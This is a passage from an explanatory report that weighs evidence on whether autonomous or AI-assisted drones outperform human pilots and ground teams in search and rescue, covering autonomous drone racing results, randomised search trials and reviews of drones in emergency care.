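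*To Swarm or Not to Swarm* comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. The same people supervised 20 drones in a simulated sea search in three ways: by setting a route for each drone, by assigning areas to the whole swarm, and by combining the two. But a person gave the orders in all three, so the experiment compares methods of control and can't show whether software searches better than a pilot.

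Other work on automated search mostly compares one program with another. The language-model planner described earlier wasn't tested against an experienced search manager with the same clues. The drone that used airborne optical sectioning to find people in forests was tested in real flights, but its developers didn't compare it with a human pilot.

In the simplest useful experiment, which would be cheap, a crew would search the same area twice with the same drone and the same people watching the video, once with the pilot steering by hand and once with the drone flying parallel lines by itself. The organisers would move the targets between searches and vary which method came first from crew to crew. Parallel lines should leave fewer gaps, but a pilot can turn aside when something looks odd. It's hard to guess which matters more along a winding river, where a drone flying a fixed pattern may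 spend much of its time over dry fields.

### What do racing drones show?

Software has most clearly matched the best people at the flying itself. *MonoRace* (2026) reports that in 2022 a system called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. The paper describes a new system from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, which competed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It beat the other autonomous teams, then won a knockout tournament against the best human pilots. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, reports that the Delft system defeated three former world champions.

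MonoRace flew at up to 100 km/h without satellite positioning. It estimated its position from one forward-facing camera, motion sensors and a model of how the drone moves. Many autopilots turn a planned route into motor commands through several stages of control. MonoRace instead uses a small neural network that produces them directly, 500 times a second, as 张 (2026) explains in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*. The organisers supplied the drones and the course, so the team could not design its own hardware.

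Those reports appeared in October 2026, when the journal *Science Robotics* published the research, but they describe the 2025 race. A human won the next season's final in January 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine contest, on a course he knew by heart. The Malaysian news agency Bernama reports that the last race was decided when the drone hit a gate and could not recover.

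The drones and the human pilots each won one of the two finals, and the drones used different software in each final. The best drones and the best pilots therefore seem roughly equal at this sport. Either would probably beat an ordinary rescue pilot around the gates.

A race course is a narrow test, though. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the Abu Dhabi event, where drones flew through identical gates 1.5 metres square in an area 95 metres by 28. The gates mark the route and help the drone work out where it is. A drone flying over a flood has no marked safe route. A power line may be too thin for its camera to pick out until the drone is very close, rain can blur the lens, and a flooded street may look nothing like its training images.

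Mistakes are also more dangerous in a rescue than in a race. A racing team can accept a high chance of crashing if the drone is fast enough when it finishes, and nobody stands under the course. A rescue drone that clips a wire may fall on the people it was sent to find. *On Your Own* (2025), by researchers at the Technology Innovation Institute, still lists safety as an open research question, along with races that mix human-piloted and autonomous drones, and the transfer of skills from simulation to reality.

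A search drone also has little use for racing speed, because its images would blur. In dull light, a camera might need an exposure of a hundredth of a second, and at 100 km/h the drone moves 28 cm in that time. From 100 metres up, with the colour camera described earlier, that smears each point on the ground across about ten pixels, which is more than the width of a person's head. Even at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the smear is about four pixels, which is already a problem.

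The ability to fly with one camera and no satellite signal could be more useful, for example under a bridge or inside a damaged building. Development is continuing without human opponents. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes an American contest in which every team used the same drone, with a single camera and no satellite positioning, laser scanner or pilot. Because the contest only compares the teams' software, it can't show whether any of it flies better than a person.

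### Do drones bring help sooner?

Rescue services ultimately want to know whether drones get help to victims sooner. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials, but with human pilots. In Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues' *Drone Efficacy Study* (2018), search and rescue professionals in Ireland and Wales had 60 minutes to find a target in hilly country. A draw decided who searched with a drone and who searched only on foot. The pilots steered by hand throughout, with no automated flight patterns.

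The ground teams found the target more often, while the drone teams were faster when they found it:

| | Drone teams | Ground teams |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 30 | 20 |
| Targets found | 23 (77%) | 17 (85%) |
| Average time when found | 19.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
| Average time if each failure counts as 60 minutes | 28.7 minutes | 27.0 minutes |

The difference in the share found could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 15 points in favour of the drones to 29 points in favour of the ground teams. The study's main result was that drone teams were 191 seconds faster, based on 19 pairs of searches in which both sides succeeded. The ground teams made only 17 finds, so some finds presumably appear in more than one pair.

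Leaving out the failures also favours a method that does well on easy searches and fails on hard ones. The last row of the table, calculated from the published averages, counts every failed search as the full hour, which puts the ground teams slightly ahead. Neither lead is reliable, because only eight drone teams and five ground teams carried out the 50 searches, and one good or bad team could shift the averages.

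The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) press release *Drones help search and rescue teams find victims faster, new study shows* describes the 50 searches as the work of 50 teams, which makes the evidence sound much broader than it was. DJI helped run the study, and one of its employees was a co-author. To their credit, the partners published the lower success rate along with the faster times.

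Several difficulties explain much of the drone teams' performance. The target, an empty black and yellow water-rescue suit, was hard to see on video in full sun. The teams had many false positives, some pilots didn't know all their camera settings, and some ran out of batteries. Nobody brought a thermal camera, because it would have produced too many false alarms in such warm weather. Searchers told the organisers that finding a victim with a drone was harder than they had expected.

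Earlier tests by some of the same researchers suggest that the terrain matters too. In Italy in 2016, they compared a ground team, a team that studied a drone map beforehand and a team that used a drone during the search. On a glacier, all three teams took about the same time. In flatter woodland, the team with the map was faster than the ground team. Eyerman and colleagues report that the team with the live drone was no faster, but it could rule out areas from the air, which halved the effort of searching.

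A randomised trial published in 2023 gives stronger evidence that drones save time. Six mountain rescue teams of four people carried out 24 missions, and each team searched both with and without a drone, so differences in skill between teams could not explain the result. On average, teams located the patient in 14.6 minutes with a drone and 20.6 minutes without, and began treatment after 15.7 minutes instead of 22.4. Both differences were statistically significant. Reaching someone in cold water six or seven minutes sooner could save their life, though the trial took place in mountains and the patient was not drifting downstream.

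In *Drone Applications for Emergency and Urgent Care*, Sanz-Martos, López-Franco and colleagues (2022) reviewed six studies published up to 2020. In the three that measured searches, the drone groups reached the victim significantly sooner and covered more ground. The review counts how many studies favoured drones but doesn't combine their results, so it gives no overall estimate of the time saved. The participants and researchers also knew who had a drone, which is difficult to avoid but could affect how hard people tried.

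Drones did not improve triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, in either of the review's two triage studies. In one, triage took longer with a drone and was no more accurate. The other found no difference in quality. The review still concludes that drones improve the quality of care, which its triage results don't support.

Sanz-Martos and colleagues report that the drone group in the same trial was about 3.5 minutes slower. A later review, *Unmanned aerial vehicles in prehospital emergency care*, describes the trial as a success in which the drone group finished triage sooner, in an average of 3.63 minutes by day. That figure is probably the extra time, misreported as the total.

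Drones do better when the crew already knows where the person is. According to Surman and Lockey, drones have delivered flotation devices to people in the water significantly faster than standard rescue methods, even in poor weather. *Drone-delivery of defibrillators reduces time to defibrillation in a ski resort* (van Veelen, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a randomised simulation. In these cases the drone is faster because it flies straight over obstacles that slow people down. That should also help in a flood, and it doesn't require a detector or a learned planner.

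### What the trials leave out

Most of these trials used a simulated victim, usually an actor or an empty suit, who stayed where the organisers had put them. Drone crews and ground teams would probably both find a suit on a hillside more easily than a body in driftwood, but the harder search might not slow them equally. Muddy water might make the drone's camera useless, or it might stop the ground team from entering the area.

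Some trials also changed more than one thing. *The potential use of unmanned aircraft systems (drones)* (2017) describes a randomised simulation of a search for an unconscious victim on snow. The control team searched for and reached the victim on foot, while the study looked at motorised transport for rescuers as well as drones. If the group with both arrives sooner, the vehicle may account for much of the time saved.

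Reports from real rescues involve actual victims, but they usually have no comparison group and rarely count failures. In EENA's press release, a DJI director said only that drones had rescued at least 160 people around the world. Surman and Lockey report that some mountain rescue teams have suggested drones can cut the time to find avalanche victims by up to 50%, but that is the best case. The lifts in Guangxi probably saved lives, but human pilots performed them, so they aren't evidence that AI assistance improves rescues either.

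Testing the software's contribution would take at least three groups: a ground team, a team with a piloted drone, and a team with an AI-assisted drone. Without the piloted-drone team, any advantage the AI-assisted team had over the ground team could come entirely from having a camera in the air. For example, if an AI-assisted team in the 2023 trial had located its patients in 14.6 minutes on average, the same as with piloted drones, it would have beaten the ground teams by six minutes without any benefit from the software.
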